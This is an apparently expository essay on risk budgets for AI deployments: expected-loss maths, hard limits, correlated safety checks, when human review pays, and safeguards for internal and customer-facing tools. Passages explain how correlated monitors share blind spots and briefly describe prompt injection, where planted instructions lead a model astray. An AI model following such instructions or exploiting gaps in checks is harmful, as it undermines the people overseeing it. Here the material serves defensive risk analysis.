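The dollar scale ignores how much people use a system. A document search for 50 employees gets the same budget as one for 50,000, so the larger company's search would have to be about a thousand times more reliable per query, with no clear reason why its employees need that. Bajaj's scale avoids this problem because it permits more failures as the number of requests rises, but this means it puts no limit on the total harm.

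A more serious objection is that the dollar scale counts severity twice. If each failure of an internal tool costs $1,000, an annual budget of $50,000 allows 50 failures a year. If each failure of a safety-critical system costs $1 million, the same budget allows only one failure in 20 years, so the higher damage already makes the limit a thousand times stricter. Gooen's scale then cuts the safety-critical budget to at most $1,000, or one failure in a thousand years. If the $1 million already covers all the harm from a failure, nothing justifies this second reduction.

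Following the scale could also waste money. A company might have to spend $20,000 to cut a safety-critical system's expected loss from $2,000 to $1,000, even though the same $20,000 would have prevented $40,000 of losses from an internal tool that was already within its risk budget.

Gooen's comparison with nuclear power doesn't fit the scale of risk budgets. He assumes a target of one chance in a million of core damage per reactor each year and damage of $10 billion, which gives an expected loss of $10,000 a year. That is ten times the highest budget for a safety-critical system and a hundred times the highest for one that could cause a catastrophe. The site's glossary gives a looser nuclear target, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, which would raise the expected loss to between $100,000 and $1 million. Gooen uses the comparison to suggest that the research assistant's expected loss,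 about $8,000 a year, is similar to a reactor's. The assistant's corrected figure is about $20,000.

The best reply to the double-counting objection is that the smaller budgets protect people who never agreed to the risk. A pedestrian gets nothing from a carmaker's savings on brakes, so it seems right to set a stricter limit than a cost comparison would give.

This reply supports a stricter limit, but not Gooen's scale. The limit should depend on who bears the harm, and the type of system is only a rough guide to that. The limit should also apply to the chance of injury, because under a dollar budget, a company that halved the compensation for each injury could injure twice as many people.

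The smaller budgets might also serve as a margin for error, because estimates of rare disasters are unreliable. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Quantified Risk Budgeting* cites pharmacology, where safety margins of 100 to 1,000 times are normal. But a company that wants a margin should apply it to the probability estimate, where others can see it and reduce it as evidence improves.

### Pricing some harms and capping others

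*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), short for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, treats the two kinds of harm separately. Some failures have a defensible price, such as a mistaken refund, wasted staff time or a contractual penalty. Others, such as a severe clinical error or a leak of sensitive personal data, can only be ranked by severity. The company prices the first kind and puts a *hard limit* on the second, a cap on its probability that no saving or benefit can offset. Harm to people who did not accept the risk gets a hard limit by default, as does harm that the company could price only by making assumptions.

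For the priced failures, the expected cost of a request is:

*C* = computing + retries + human review + Σ *p*ₖ*L*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the probability of failure *k* on each request and *L*ₖ is the damage it does. The company then chooses the system with the highest net value:

*U* − λ*C*

*U* is the expected value of correctly completed requests, and λ converts costs into the same units as value, so it equals 1 if both are in dollars. The company may choose only among systems that meet every hard limit:

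*p*ₖ ≤ εₖ

where εₖ is the highest acceptable probability of failure *k*. A priced failure can have such a limit too. The system must also stay within limits on its average response time, its exposure of private data and its use of computing resources.

Abbas and colleagues subtract cost from value because dividing value by cost would give high scores to systems that do very little very cheaply. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1. One system answers 20% of requests correctly at $0.01 per request, and another answers 90% correctly at $0.10. The first has the higher ratio of value to cost, at 20 to 9. But a sensible operator would choose the second, because its net value is $0.80 per request, compared with $0.19 for the first.

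This changes the decision about the research assistant's verifier. Suppose malicious code would expose customers' personal data, and the company sets a hard limit of 1 in 100,000 a month. Gooen's estimate of 1 in 10,000 is above that limit. With the verifier, the probability falls to 1 in a million, which is within it. The $99 saving no longer matters, because the company must buy the verifier, find a cheaper way to meet the limit, or stop the assistant from deploying code. For buggy code that costs only the company money, it can still compare the cost of better tests with the losses they prevent.

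With a hard limit, as with an expected loss, the company still has to estimate the probability, and it will not have 125 years of clean records to support that estimate. If it cannot make a credible estimate, removing the dangerous permission is safer than claiming to meet the limit. The limits in RADE also apply to each request separately, so the total harm they allow grows with use. A busy system therefore needs a limit per year or per person as well.

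An average failure rate can hide harm to a particular group. Suppose 5% of requests are in a language the system handles badly, and these produce 10 severe failures per 100,000 requests, compared with 0.5 per 100,000 for all other requests. The overall rate is 0.975, just inside a limit of 1, but speakers of that language face ten times the permitted risk. Abbas and colleagues therefore want the limits to hold for each affected group, and for low-value requests as well as profitable ones.

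Hard limits still put a value on severe harm. A company that accepts a 1 in 100,000 risk, when another $50,000 would reduce it to 1 in 200,000, has decided that halving the risk isn't worth $50,000. Since the operator gains from loose limits, Abbas and colleagues argue that it should not set them alone and should at least publish them with its reasons. They present RADE as a conceptual framework and have not tested it on a working system.

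### When failures are correlated

Expected losses add up exactly, even for failures that always occur together, if each failure does the same damage whether or not the other occurs. The sum is wrong when one failure makes another worse. Suppose buggy code from the research assistant does $20,000 of damage with normal permissions but $200,000 if the coordinator has granted excessive ones. If the two failures are independent, they coincide in 0.025% of months, and the extra damage adds $45 to the expected loss. If excessive permissions always come with buggy code, the extra damage adds $900, which takes the total to $2,670 and over the budget. Banerjee and Raju treat their sum as an approximation for this reason, and require the total budget to leave room for the error.

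Multiplying risks is easier to get wrong. The site's quick reference gives a formula for a chain of independent components, 1 − Π(1 − risk), where Π means the terms are multiplied together. If each risk is a probability, the formula gives the chance that at least one component fails, which is 8.4% a month for the assistant's six failures. But the site defines a component's risk in dollars, and entering $150, $1,100 and $520 gives a meaningless answer of about 85 million.

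The usual case for adding more checks also relies on multiplication. The *catch rate* of a check is the share of harmful outputs or actions that it stops. If three checks each have a catch rate of 90% and their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of harmful actions get past all three. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Entanglements* assumes that 5% get through when the checks share blind spots, which is fifty times as many.

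A simple model produces the same figure. Suppose that the three checks behave as one for half of harmful actions, so 10% of those get through, and are independent for the other half, so 0.1% get through. The average is about 5%. In this model, adding more checks of the same kind, even ten in total, would hardly help, because 10% of the first half would still get through.

It is hard to estimate what share of harmful actions several correlated checks will stop together, but there is a lower limit. If any one check can block an action, three checks that each stop 90% of harmful actions must together stop at least 90%, even if the second and third add nothing. Delegation Risk Framework's *Solutions & Mitigations* estimates that three such checks, when correlated, might stop only about 85%, which is impossible under that condition.

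Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Definitions* points out that two AI models with similar training may make the same mistakes even if they never interact. A second model from the same provider is therefore a weaker check on the first than one would expect from its catch rate alone. A reviewer, whether a model or a person, can also pick up the first model's mistakes by reading its summary instead of the original material. Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, discusses having employees form their own judgement before they consult an AI, which he expects to take months of redesigning how they work.

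Testing checks together is the most direct way to find out how far they overlap. A company can run the same 1,000 harmful actions through all three checks and count how many get past every one. If 50 do, the company should use a 5% miss rate in its budget, even if the separate catch rates imply a different figure. That rate holds only for harmful actions like those in the test.

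## How much safeguarding is enough, and when calculating it pays

Staying within a risk budget is not enough to show that a deployment's safeguards are right, because the deployment may still have a flaw that $100 would fix. The proportionate constraint level is the point at which the burden of the next safeguard, in money, delay, lost functions and staff attention, would exceed the loss it prevents. An organisation should apply this rule only after it has met every hard limit and every *legal minimum*, meaning the safeguards that the law requires regardless of the organisation's own calculation.

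### Adding safeguards

Suppose an agent's mistakes cost $20,000 a year on average. Automated tests would cost $2,000 a year and prevent half of that loss. A second check would cost $9,000 a year and prevent 80% of any remaining loss. Without the tests, the second check would prevent $16,000 of loss, well above its cost. With the tests in place, only $10,000 of loss remains, so the check would prevent $8,000, which is less than it costs.

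| Safeguards | Yearly cost | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Tests | $2,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Second check | $9,000 | $4,000 | $13,000 |
| Both | $11,000 | $2,000 | $13,000 |

Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), written for offshore operators, describes the same effect. A complex measure may be reasonable on its own but not once a simpler one is in place. British operators may reject a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, so they cannot stop at the break-even point. This rule makes sense when the people at risk are not the ones saving the money.

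An organisation that considers safeguards one at a time can also stop adding them too early. A log prevents nothing if nobody reads it, and an engineer on call cannot respond to damage that no log reveals. The two together may be well worth what they cost, even though each looks worthless alone. When safeguards depend on each other, it is better to compare whole packages, as in the table.

### When a person should review a case

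Human review is expensive, so an organisation usually has to choose which cases get it. Let *p* be the probability that the AI's output is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong output takes effect, *r* the reviewer's catch rate and *c* the cost of one review. Without review, the expected loss is *pL*. With review, the organisation pays *c* and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, for a total of *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Review is therefore cheaper when:

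*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer catches 90% of errors, each error costs $500 and a review costs $5, then each review prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × $500 = $9. Review would cost more than it saves if the error rate fell below 1.1%, the cost of an error below $278 or the catch rate below 50%. The catch rate is probably the easiest of these to overestimate, because a company rarely sees the errors that its reviewers approve.

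*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives much the same rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Lonkar also wants companies to count the correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. If the reviewer in the example wrongly changes 1% of correct outputs, and each change costs $500, these errors cost an average of $4.90 per case. The benefit of review then falls from $9 to $4.10 per case, and review no longer pays.

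The rule is closely related to one in C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which considers pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Rejecting more inputs leaves fewer errors among the rest, but someone has to deal with the rejected ones. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a cost-based version, in which the system should reject an input whenever the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the cost of rejecting it. If a reviewer who never makes mistakes handles every rejected input, that condition is *p* × *L* > *c*. Review is less worthwhile if the reviewer is imperfect, and the break-even error probability in the example rises from 1% to 1.1%.

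Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in the estimates worsen the trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. Inaccurate estimates are a serious problem for language models that decide for themselves when to ask for help. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. The models' average accuracy was between 75% and 80%, but their estimates of it, inferred from how often they asked for help, ranged from 76% to 97%.

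The models also differed in how much risk they would take. When a prompt stated how accurate a prediction was likely to be, some tended to act on it at little more than 50% accuracy, while others still tended to refer the decision to a person when accuracy was 90%. If an error costs four times as much as a review, a model should act only when accuracy is above 75%. Stating the costs and letting one small model reason at length raised its share of correct decisions from 62% to 79%. Training it on worked examples raised this to 100%, but the share fell to about 84% when the prompt left out the accuracy.

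Newer models have surpassed all eight and may assess themselves more accurately. It still seems safer to estimate *p* from measured errors on similar cases and have ordinary software apply the threshold.

A review costs more than the reviewer's wages. *Queue & AI* (2026) also counts the delay that each review causes for other cases in the queue. If a $5 review causes another $5 of delay, its full cost is $10, more than the $9 it saves. The queue grows as a company sends more cases to review, so a rule that works on a quiet day may send too many cases for review on a busy one.

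How many of an AI agent's actions to review depends partly on whether errors build on one another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the harm from an unreviewed action with the cost of reviewing it. If all actions are alike and errors stay separate, the agent's owner should review every action when the harm exceeds the cost, and none otherwise. If later actions rely on earlier ones that nobody reviewed, reviewing only some actions can be best. In one illustration, the harm per action starts at 80% of the review cost, and the owner should review 92% of actions, although under the simpler rule they would review none.

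Gooen offers a quicker rule in the Delegation Risk Framework's *Implementation Decision Guide*. An agent may act alone if someone can reverse the action within an hour and a mistake would cost less than $1,000. Actions that can't be reversed in that time need human approval. The rule is easy to apply but ignores the probability of error. If a review costs $5 and catches 90% of mistakes, the $1,000 cut-off is right only if the AI makes a mistake in about one of every 180 cases. The rule would also require approval for an irreversible action that could lose $10, even though at a 2% error rate the $5 review would prevent only 18 cents of loss on average.

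When no one can put a defensible price on the harm, the formula does not apply, and a hard limit determines how much safeguarding is enough. Abbas and colleagues therefore accept human review that costs more than it saves if the system needs it to stay within such a limit.

### When a calculation is worth making

These sums take minutes, but good estimates of *p* and *L* can take months. Whether to make them is itself a decision about costs and benefits:

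1. A calculation prevents no harm by itself. It helps only if the organisation then makes a different choice.
2. If the same choice would be best whatever the result, the calculation is worth nothing.
3. If the result could change the choice, the calculation is worth the average saving from choosing better.
4. The calculation costs money and time, which the organisation must subtract from that saving.

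An organisation should therefore calculate how much safeguarding is enough only where it expects better choices to save more than the calculation costs. This argument comes from decision theory, and *Value-of-Information*, a Stanford teaching page, includes the second premise as a basic rule.

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) argue that a company gains nothing from testing the agents it uses, however accurate the tests, if engineers cannot make repairs or have fixed the repair schedule in advance. Test results can also go out of date. They studied an agent that conducts job interviews and found that its reliability changed even between recorded updates. After about five weeks, the uncertainty in an old evaluation was as large as the biggest difference they had seen across an update. That estimate rests on a few sudden changes and is imprecise, but a company may well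 have to repeat its calculation several times a year.

### The same choice in the four categories

Suppose strict safeguards cost $20,000 a year more than light ones and remove 80% of the expected loss. They pay for themselves when that loss is above $25,000 a year, since 80% of $25,000 is $20,000. The organisation does not know the loss but could learn it from a perfect study. Without a study, it chooses whichever safeguards are cheaper on average, counting the losses that remain. Assume for now that no law or hard limit determines the choice.

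| Deployment | Possible expected loss per year | Choice without a study | Value of a perfect study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tool | $500 to $5,000 | Light | $0 |
| Customer-facing product | $10,000 or $60,000, equally likely | Strict | $6,000 |
| Autonomous agent | $5,000 or $500,000, equally likely | Strict | $8,000 |
| Safety-critical system | Always above $25,000 | Strict | $0 |

For the internal tool, strict safeguards would save at most $4,000, so no study could justify them. The customer-facing product has an average loss of $35,000, so the company would choose strict safeguards. If the true loss is $10,000, they save only $8,000, which is $12,000 less than they cost. A perfect study would prevent this waste half the time, so it is worth $6,000. For the agent, the possible waste is $16,000, so the study is worth $8,000. The safety-critical system needs strict safeguards whatever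 the study finds.

The agent's average loss is about seven times the product's, but studying the agent is worth only a third more than studying the product, because the company would choose strict safeguards for both even without a study. A study can save money only by showing that the safeguards are unnecessary, so it can't be worth more than the $20,000 they cost.

The study's value depends mainly on how close light and strict safeguards are in average cost. If the chance that the agent's loss is $500,000 were 1% instead of 50%, light safeguards would be cheaper on average and a perfect study would be worth $3,800. The study is worth most, about $15,400, when that chance is around 4%, because the two levels of safeguards then cost the same on average.

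No real study is perfect, and errors matter more for the agent than for the customer-facing product. A study that identifies the true loss 80% of the time is still worth $2,000 for the customer-facing product, but it is worth nothing for the agent. Even after a reassuring result, there is a 20% chance that the agent's loss is $500,000, so the average loss is $104,000 and strict safeguards are still the better choice. The study would have to be right about 96% of the time to justify lighter safeguards. A study that accurate is expensive when failures are rare. Lonkar calculates that a company needs about 2,995 independent cases without a single error to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

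The result also depends on what the company would otherwise do. If it were about to launch the agent with light safeguards, a perfect study would be worth $190,000. But the company could gain $182,000 of that by adopting the strict safeguards without a study.

### Quick checks before detailed studies

Someone should still look at the internal tool, despite its zero in the table. The tool gets a zero only because we assume the company already knows that the loss from it is small, and that assumption may be wrong. Delegation Risk suggests a minimum process for low-risk tools: list the components, estimate the worst damage each could cause, and go through a list of basic limits. This takes half an hour, or $50 if staff time costs $100 an hour, not counting the time to set up monitoring.

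Suppose one in a hundred supposedly low-stakes tools has an expected loss of $200,000 a year because someone gave it a powerful access key. Finding that tool and applying strict safeguards would save $140,000. If a quick check always finds it, the check is worth an average of $1,400 per tool. The quick check costs much less than that, but a detailed study of every tool would cost more.

Offshore engineers use a similar sequence. NOPSEMA's *Risk assessment* (2020), guidance from Australia's offshore safety regulator, suggests starting with simple techniques and saving detailed work for areas of high risk or uncertainty. Oil & Gas UK sorts decisions by novelty, uncertainty and potential harm. Established good practice is usually enough for familiar risks, while less certain ones also need a risk assessment. For new and unproven technology, operators should make cautious assumptions and install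 safeguards that uncertain figures alone might not justify.

Oil & Gas UK also sees little benefit in fully quantifying most workplace risks, because there is too little accurate data to distinguish between the options. Sometimes even a severe risk doesn't need a number. If a platform can withstand the largest possible explosion, nobody needs to know how often explosions happen. For the same reason, nobody needs to estimate a risk to justify the rule about backup keys that would probably have saved PocketOS.

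### What else could support Gooen's ranking

Gooen's ranking puts safety-critical applications at the top, but in the example the value of calculating rises and then falls back to zero. The ranking therefore needs a justification other than the choice between light and strict safeguards.

The best argument for calculating when stakes are high is that developers must divide their effort among many safeguards. A braking system needs strict safeguards, but its maker still has to choose which ones to use and how much to spend on each. Zhang and Esposito give a simple case in which engineers can repair only one of two faults, so the value of learning which is worse is the difference between them. That difference tends to grow with the stakes, as does spending on safeguards. If better estimates make each dollar of safeguards 10% more effective, they are worth $50 for a tool with $500 of safeguards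 and $100,000 for a braking system with $1 million.

Money for safeguards should go where it reduces expected loss the most. Gooen's decision guide recommends working first on the component with the highest expected loss, but that component may be expensive to improve. In the research assistant, the code deployer had an expected loss of $1,100 a month and the coordinator $520. If $100 a month would remove a tenth of the deployer's loss or half of the coordinator's, the company should spend it on the coordinator, where it saves $260 a month instead of $110. For research, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly recommends the experiments that would most change the uncertainty about the risk. Rankings like these are also less sensitive to errors than the estimates themselves, because an error that doubles every estimate leaves the order unchanged.

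A calculation that changes none of a manufacturer's own choices can also be useful if it convinces a regulator, customer or insurer. If a $100,000 analysis wins approval worth $2 million, it is worth paying for even if the manufacturer learns nothing from it. This helps explain why Gooen considers budgeting essential for safety-critical applications. But the other party has to want that kind of evidence, and a regulator who asks for test results may have no use for an expected loss in dollars.

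Finally, analysis can reveal failures nobody had listed, whereas the example assumes the company already knows the possible losses. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, a method in which engineers examine how the parts of a system control one another and how that control could fail. In a pilot at Google, two engineers using the method part-time for five months found defects behind at least four major incidents. Google would probably have avoided those incidents if the analysis had been done at the start.

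An agent with many tools probably has more hidden interactions than a document search, so this benefit should also rise with the system's complexity. The pilot is good evidence for analysing complex systems. But the engineers found the defects by searching methodically, which doesn't require probabilities, so the pilot is weak evidence for giving those systems a numerical risk budget.

### The problem of invented numbers

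A risk budget is meant to help people compare different kinds of risk and allocate resources, but many of its inputs are guesses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them for these purposes.

A guess presented as a number can be worse than admitted ignorance. A manager who hears that nobody knows how often an agent will corrupt the database may be cautious, but an expected loss of $1,770 a month sounds like a measurement, even if every probability behind it came from a ten-minute conversation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues for quantification but also warns that people give too much weight to numbers of doubtful accuracy. The person making the estimate may also want the launch to go ahead, and lowering one guess from 5% to 2%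 may be enough to get a system under its budget.

The main reply is that unstated estimates are no more reliable. A company that skips review in the earlier example is acting as if the error probability were below 1.1%, even if nobody there has thought about it. If someone writes down 0.5%, a colleague can challenge it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) argues that publishing uncertain estimates lets experts pinpoint where they disagree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adds that numerical predictions are easier to test. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and no increase appears, that is strong evidence against the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

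This reply is convincing for frequent errors. If a company guesses that its document search is wrong 1% of the time and the true figure is 5%, a few weeks of records will show the mistake. The reply is much weaker for rare disasters such as the research assistant's malicious code, because a company's own records can hardly test an estimate of how likely they are. Writing the estimate down still lets others question it, but they may have no better evidence. Abbas and colleagues are right that a good score shows only that someone has written down the assumptions about harm, and does not make the harm acceptable.

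For rare disasters, it is often easier to calculate how likely the event must be for a safeguard to pay for itself than to estimate how likely it actually is. Suppose the strict safeguards in the example protect against a single event that would cost $1 million. They pay for themselves if the event's probability is above 2.5% a year. One engineer might estimate 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in 200, but both figures are below 2.5%. If the company could survive the loss and the event breaks no hard limit, the engineers can decide against the strict safeguards without settling their disagreement.

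The Delegation Risk Framework's *Estimates Registry* recommends ranges because single figures can lead to poor decisions near a threshold. It labels its most speculative estimates as not yet suitable for decisions. If a range lies entirely on one side of the threshold, as the internal tool's $500 to $5,000 does, a rough estimate is enough. The agent's possible losses lie on both sides, so its owner has to find better evidence or choose safeguards that work without it.

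*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) discusses a guide with similar advice for governments. When they cannot predict how likely or severe a harm will be, they can make society less vulnerable, limit how far the harm spreads and stay able to adapt. Removing a dangerous permission from an AI agent has much the same effect. The agent's owner can usually estimate the value of the work it can no longer do far better than the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

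## Light safeguards for internal tools, and what customer-facing products add

A company can launch the document search with few safeguards, but not because only employees use it. The hospital's translation aid and the recruiters' ranking tool are internal too. The search tool differs from them because its mistakes cost little more than the time of the person who asked, and that is true only under five conditions:

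1. The tool has no outside effect. It shows text to the person who asked and changes nothing else.
2. The user can easily undo a mistake, usually by ignoring the answer.
3. The tool cannot reach sensitive data.
4. Nobody uses the output to decide something about a person, such as whom to hire.
5. The user can judge whether the output is right.

### How each condition can fail

If the company lets the search tool send its answers to suppliers, a wrong payment date can reach them before any employee has read it. If the tool writes its answers into the staff handbook, an employee can delete a wrong entry, but that won't correct any contracts colleagues have already copied it into.

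Sensitive data is a problem even if the tool makes no mistakes. If the search covers salary files, an accurate answer can reveal a colleague's pay to an employee, and that disclosure can't be undone.

When the output informs a decision about someone else, as with the recruiters' ranking tool, an error harms that person rather than the user, who sees the output but has no obvious reason to question it.

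Users have to be able to judge an AI tool's output. For example, someone using AI-written safety instructions to learn how to cut the power to a machine before repairing it can hardly tell if a step is missing. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) reports a survey in which 20% of workers had witnessed an adverse outcome associated with an error in an AI safety document. Several workers may have seen the same incident, so the survey doesn't show how many incidents there were.

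The five conditions limit how much harm an error can do, not how often errors happen, so the company doesn't need to know the exact error rate.

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Minimal Viable Framework* has a shorter test. A system is high-risk if it can access sensitive data or take real-world actions, medium-risk if it does neither but deals with customers, and low-risk otherwise. By this test, the translation aid would be low-risk once the hospital had removed the patients' details, because the result doesn't depend on whether the nurse can judge the translation.

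### The basic safeguards

For low-risk systems, Gooen recommends five safeguards.

| Safeguard | Gooen's example | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The AI can read and write files in one folder only | Probability and damage |
| Isolation | The AI runs in a sealed-off environment with no network access | Damage |
| Output filtering | A filter looks for personal data, harmful content and breaches of policy | Probability |
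| Logging | The system records every input, output and decision, with the time | Duration |
| Escalation | Actions over $1,000 need a person's approval | Probability of costly mistakes |

Duration matters because many faults do damage every day until someone notices. Suppose a fault has a 10% chance of occurring in a year, costs $200 a day and lasts 30 days. The expected loss is 0.1 × $200 × 30, or $600 a year. Halving the probability, the daily cost or the duration would halve the expected loss.

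Least privilege is usually the most useful of these safeguards for an internal tool, because it makes some failures impossible. A search tool with a read-only account cannot delete the documents, whatever the model outputs. Isolation matters more for a tool that runs code. If checking the log every week limits the fault above to seven days, the expected loss falls to $140 or less. Escalation has no use in a tool that takes no actions.

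For the document search, light safeguards therefore amount to a read-only account, a filter for personal data and a log that someone reads.

### Reviewing a sample

Having someone read every answer would defeat the purpose of the search tool. Reading a random sample takes much less time and is good at finding recurring faults. Suppose an update makes the tool quote an outdated travel policy, and a reviewer checks a random 5% of outputs. The chance that the sample misses all of the first 60 faulty outputs is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so the reviewer has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

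More generally, the reviewer has about a 95% chance of finding a fault when the share of answers checked, multiplied by the number of faulty answers, equals 3. For a busy tool, checking a smaller share can therefore be enough. At 10,000 queries a day, checking 0.5% means reading 50 answers a day, and the reviewer would probably find the fault by the time it had affected 600 answers. If the fault affects 1% of answers, that takes six days.

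Sampling is much worse at finding isolated errors. A 5% sample has only a 23% chance of including any output from a fault that affects five outputs. If the reviewer recognises only 60% of the faulty outputs in the sample, the chance of finding the fault that affects 60 outputs falls from 95% to 84%. Sampling suits harms that a company can tolerate for a few days, but it offers almost no protection against a single message that leaks the payroll.

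### What organisations ask of low-risk tools

Gooen's half-hour procedure in Delegation Risk allows five minutes for listing the components, ten for the worst-case damage and fifteen for the checklist of limits. For the document search, the components might be the collection of documents, the model and the chat window. At worst, the tool might reveal a confidential file, misstate a policy or let a former employee log in. The company could then remove confidential folders from the search, show the source of each answer and require a current staff account.

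The half hour covers the decisions but not all the work that follows. Gooen's schedule allows a day to set the first limits, a week for filters, logs and isolation, and two weeks for monitoring.

*Know Your Risks*, Stanford's guide to classifying AI agents, defines low risk much as the five conditions do. A low-risk system serves internal informational purposes, handles only low-risk data, has read-only access, does not affect legal or compliance outcomes, has no contact with outsiders and is easy to reverse. The sensible reading requires all of these features, although Stanford's wording is "any", because otherwise a read-only tool with access to medical records would be low-risk. The owner must complete a checklist, make users aware of good practice and keep reassessing the system as it changes.

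Stanford also classifies agents by where they act. It groups internal knowledge-base agents with other workflow agents, which need limited credentials, isolation, human review, full logs and periodic re-review. At Stanford, a document search could therefore be low-risk and still need nearly all the basic safeguards.

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) involves more work. It is used by a team with technical, legal and security expertise, although one person may fill several roles. The team works through questions in nine categories and records each risk in a workbook, then scores its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the scores. The team may accept a risk within the organisation's tolerance without further action. A loss below £10,000 counts as negligible, so most of the document search's risks would score low.

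Multiplying these scores can hide a serious risk. A 4% chance of losing £2 million scores 1 × 5, and a 90% chance of losing £5,000 scores 5 × 1. Both score 5, although the expected losses are £80,000 and £4,500. A department that accepted every risk with a score of 5 would accept both. If it spent Gooen's ten minutes considering the worst possible damage, it would identify the £2 million risk as the larger one.

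The half hour seems enough to decide on safeguards for a tool that meets all five conditions. Stanford's duty to reassess is worth adding, because a tool can stop meeting the conditions when someone connects it to a new data source or gives it permission to send messages.

### Errors that users missed

The condition that users can judge the output is the hardest to confirm. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) describes a survey by Macabacus, which sells productivity software to finance firms. In the survey, 62% of respondents believed that an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Of those, 46% chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". The survey measured beliefs rather than confirmed errors, and Macabacus benefits from such worries. But the respondents were describing their own review process, and only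 38% were confident that no error had got through.

Court filings provide firmer evidence. A lawyer can usually find out quickly whether a case exists, yet invented cases keep reaching judges. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database listed 1,455 decisions about AI-invented material by 17 May 2026, up from about 712 in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). Many of these filings came from people representing themselves, and the count can't be converted into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings used AI.

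Professionals also make this mistake. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior Crown prosecutor in England cited a case that did not exist. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer in an internet search. Someone who sees AI output in a search may not realise that it needs extra checking.

Large consultancies have also published invented material. PwC issued reports with made-up sources, including a web address ending in "chatgpt.com" (Constantin, 2026, *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*). KPMG withdrew a report after several organisations objected that its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). Those organisations already knew the facts, so they could recognise the errors.

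Two American courts published drafts written for internal use. Wingate (2025), a federal judge in Mississippi, explained in a letter that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft an order. The court posted the draft on 20 July 2025, before the usual checks, and replaced it three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections. Neals (2025), a federal judge in New Jersey, described a draft opinion that contained an intern's ChatGPT research. The court released it on 30 June, and defence lawyers pointed out errors in it on 22 July.

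Both judges already required several levels of review, including a check of the citations, but the drafts did not go through that review. The tools' output had no outside effect until a person posted the wrong file. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and staff attach printed copies of all cited cases to the final version. The printed copies are a particularly good safeguard, because nobody can print an invented case from a legal database.

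Experiments suggest that people find it harder to notice a wrong answer than to accept a right one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. A form of help called top-2 assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right. On questions it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People who worked on smaller subtasks, without seeing the AI's answers, did not show this pattern.

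Prompts that encourage people to think critically have mixed effects. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants assessed AI-generated plans and drafts in five tasks and were generally less accurate on the three that contained planted errors. People who received a prompt about the plan's assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who received one based on what-if questions missed the most. The effect was small, but a company should test such a prompt before adding it.

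Checking also has no natural end. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), notes that people usually know when they have finished creating something. Someone checking a document, however, does not know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what form it might take.

The fifth condition should therefore require that users have a quick way to check the output and a habit of doing so before they rely on it, not just the ability to judge it given unlimited time. The document search can meet this standard if each answer shows the passage it came from, so an employee can read the relevant part of the travel policy. A link alone is little evidence that the answer is correct. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still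 produced false information at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer tools may do better, but someone still has to read the passage.

### What changes when customers use the system

A shop's chatbot can run on the same model as an internal document search and still need much stronger safeguards, partly because it handles more conversations. If 0.5% of a million conversations go wrong, that is 5,000 failures, and even an unusual kind of failure will happen to somebody.

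Customers are also less able to judge the answers. An employee who gets a strange answer about travel expenses can ask a colleague, but a customer who doesn't know the returns policy may have only the chatbot to ask. Some customers are children, or are ill or distressed, and may act on advice that most adults would ignore.

Some users will try to make the system fail. In *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions in a message or document, hoping the model will follow them. A trick that works only 1% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 attempts, and software can make 300 attempts quickly. The error rate among honest customers is therefore a poor guide to how well the system will resist an attacker.

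Finally, the chatbot speaks for the company. If it invents a discount, the customer may reasonably expect to get it, and a court may require the company to honor it.

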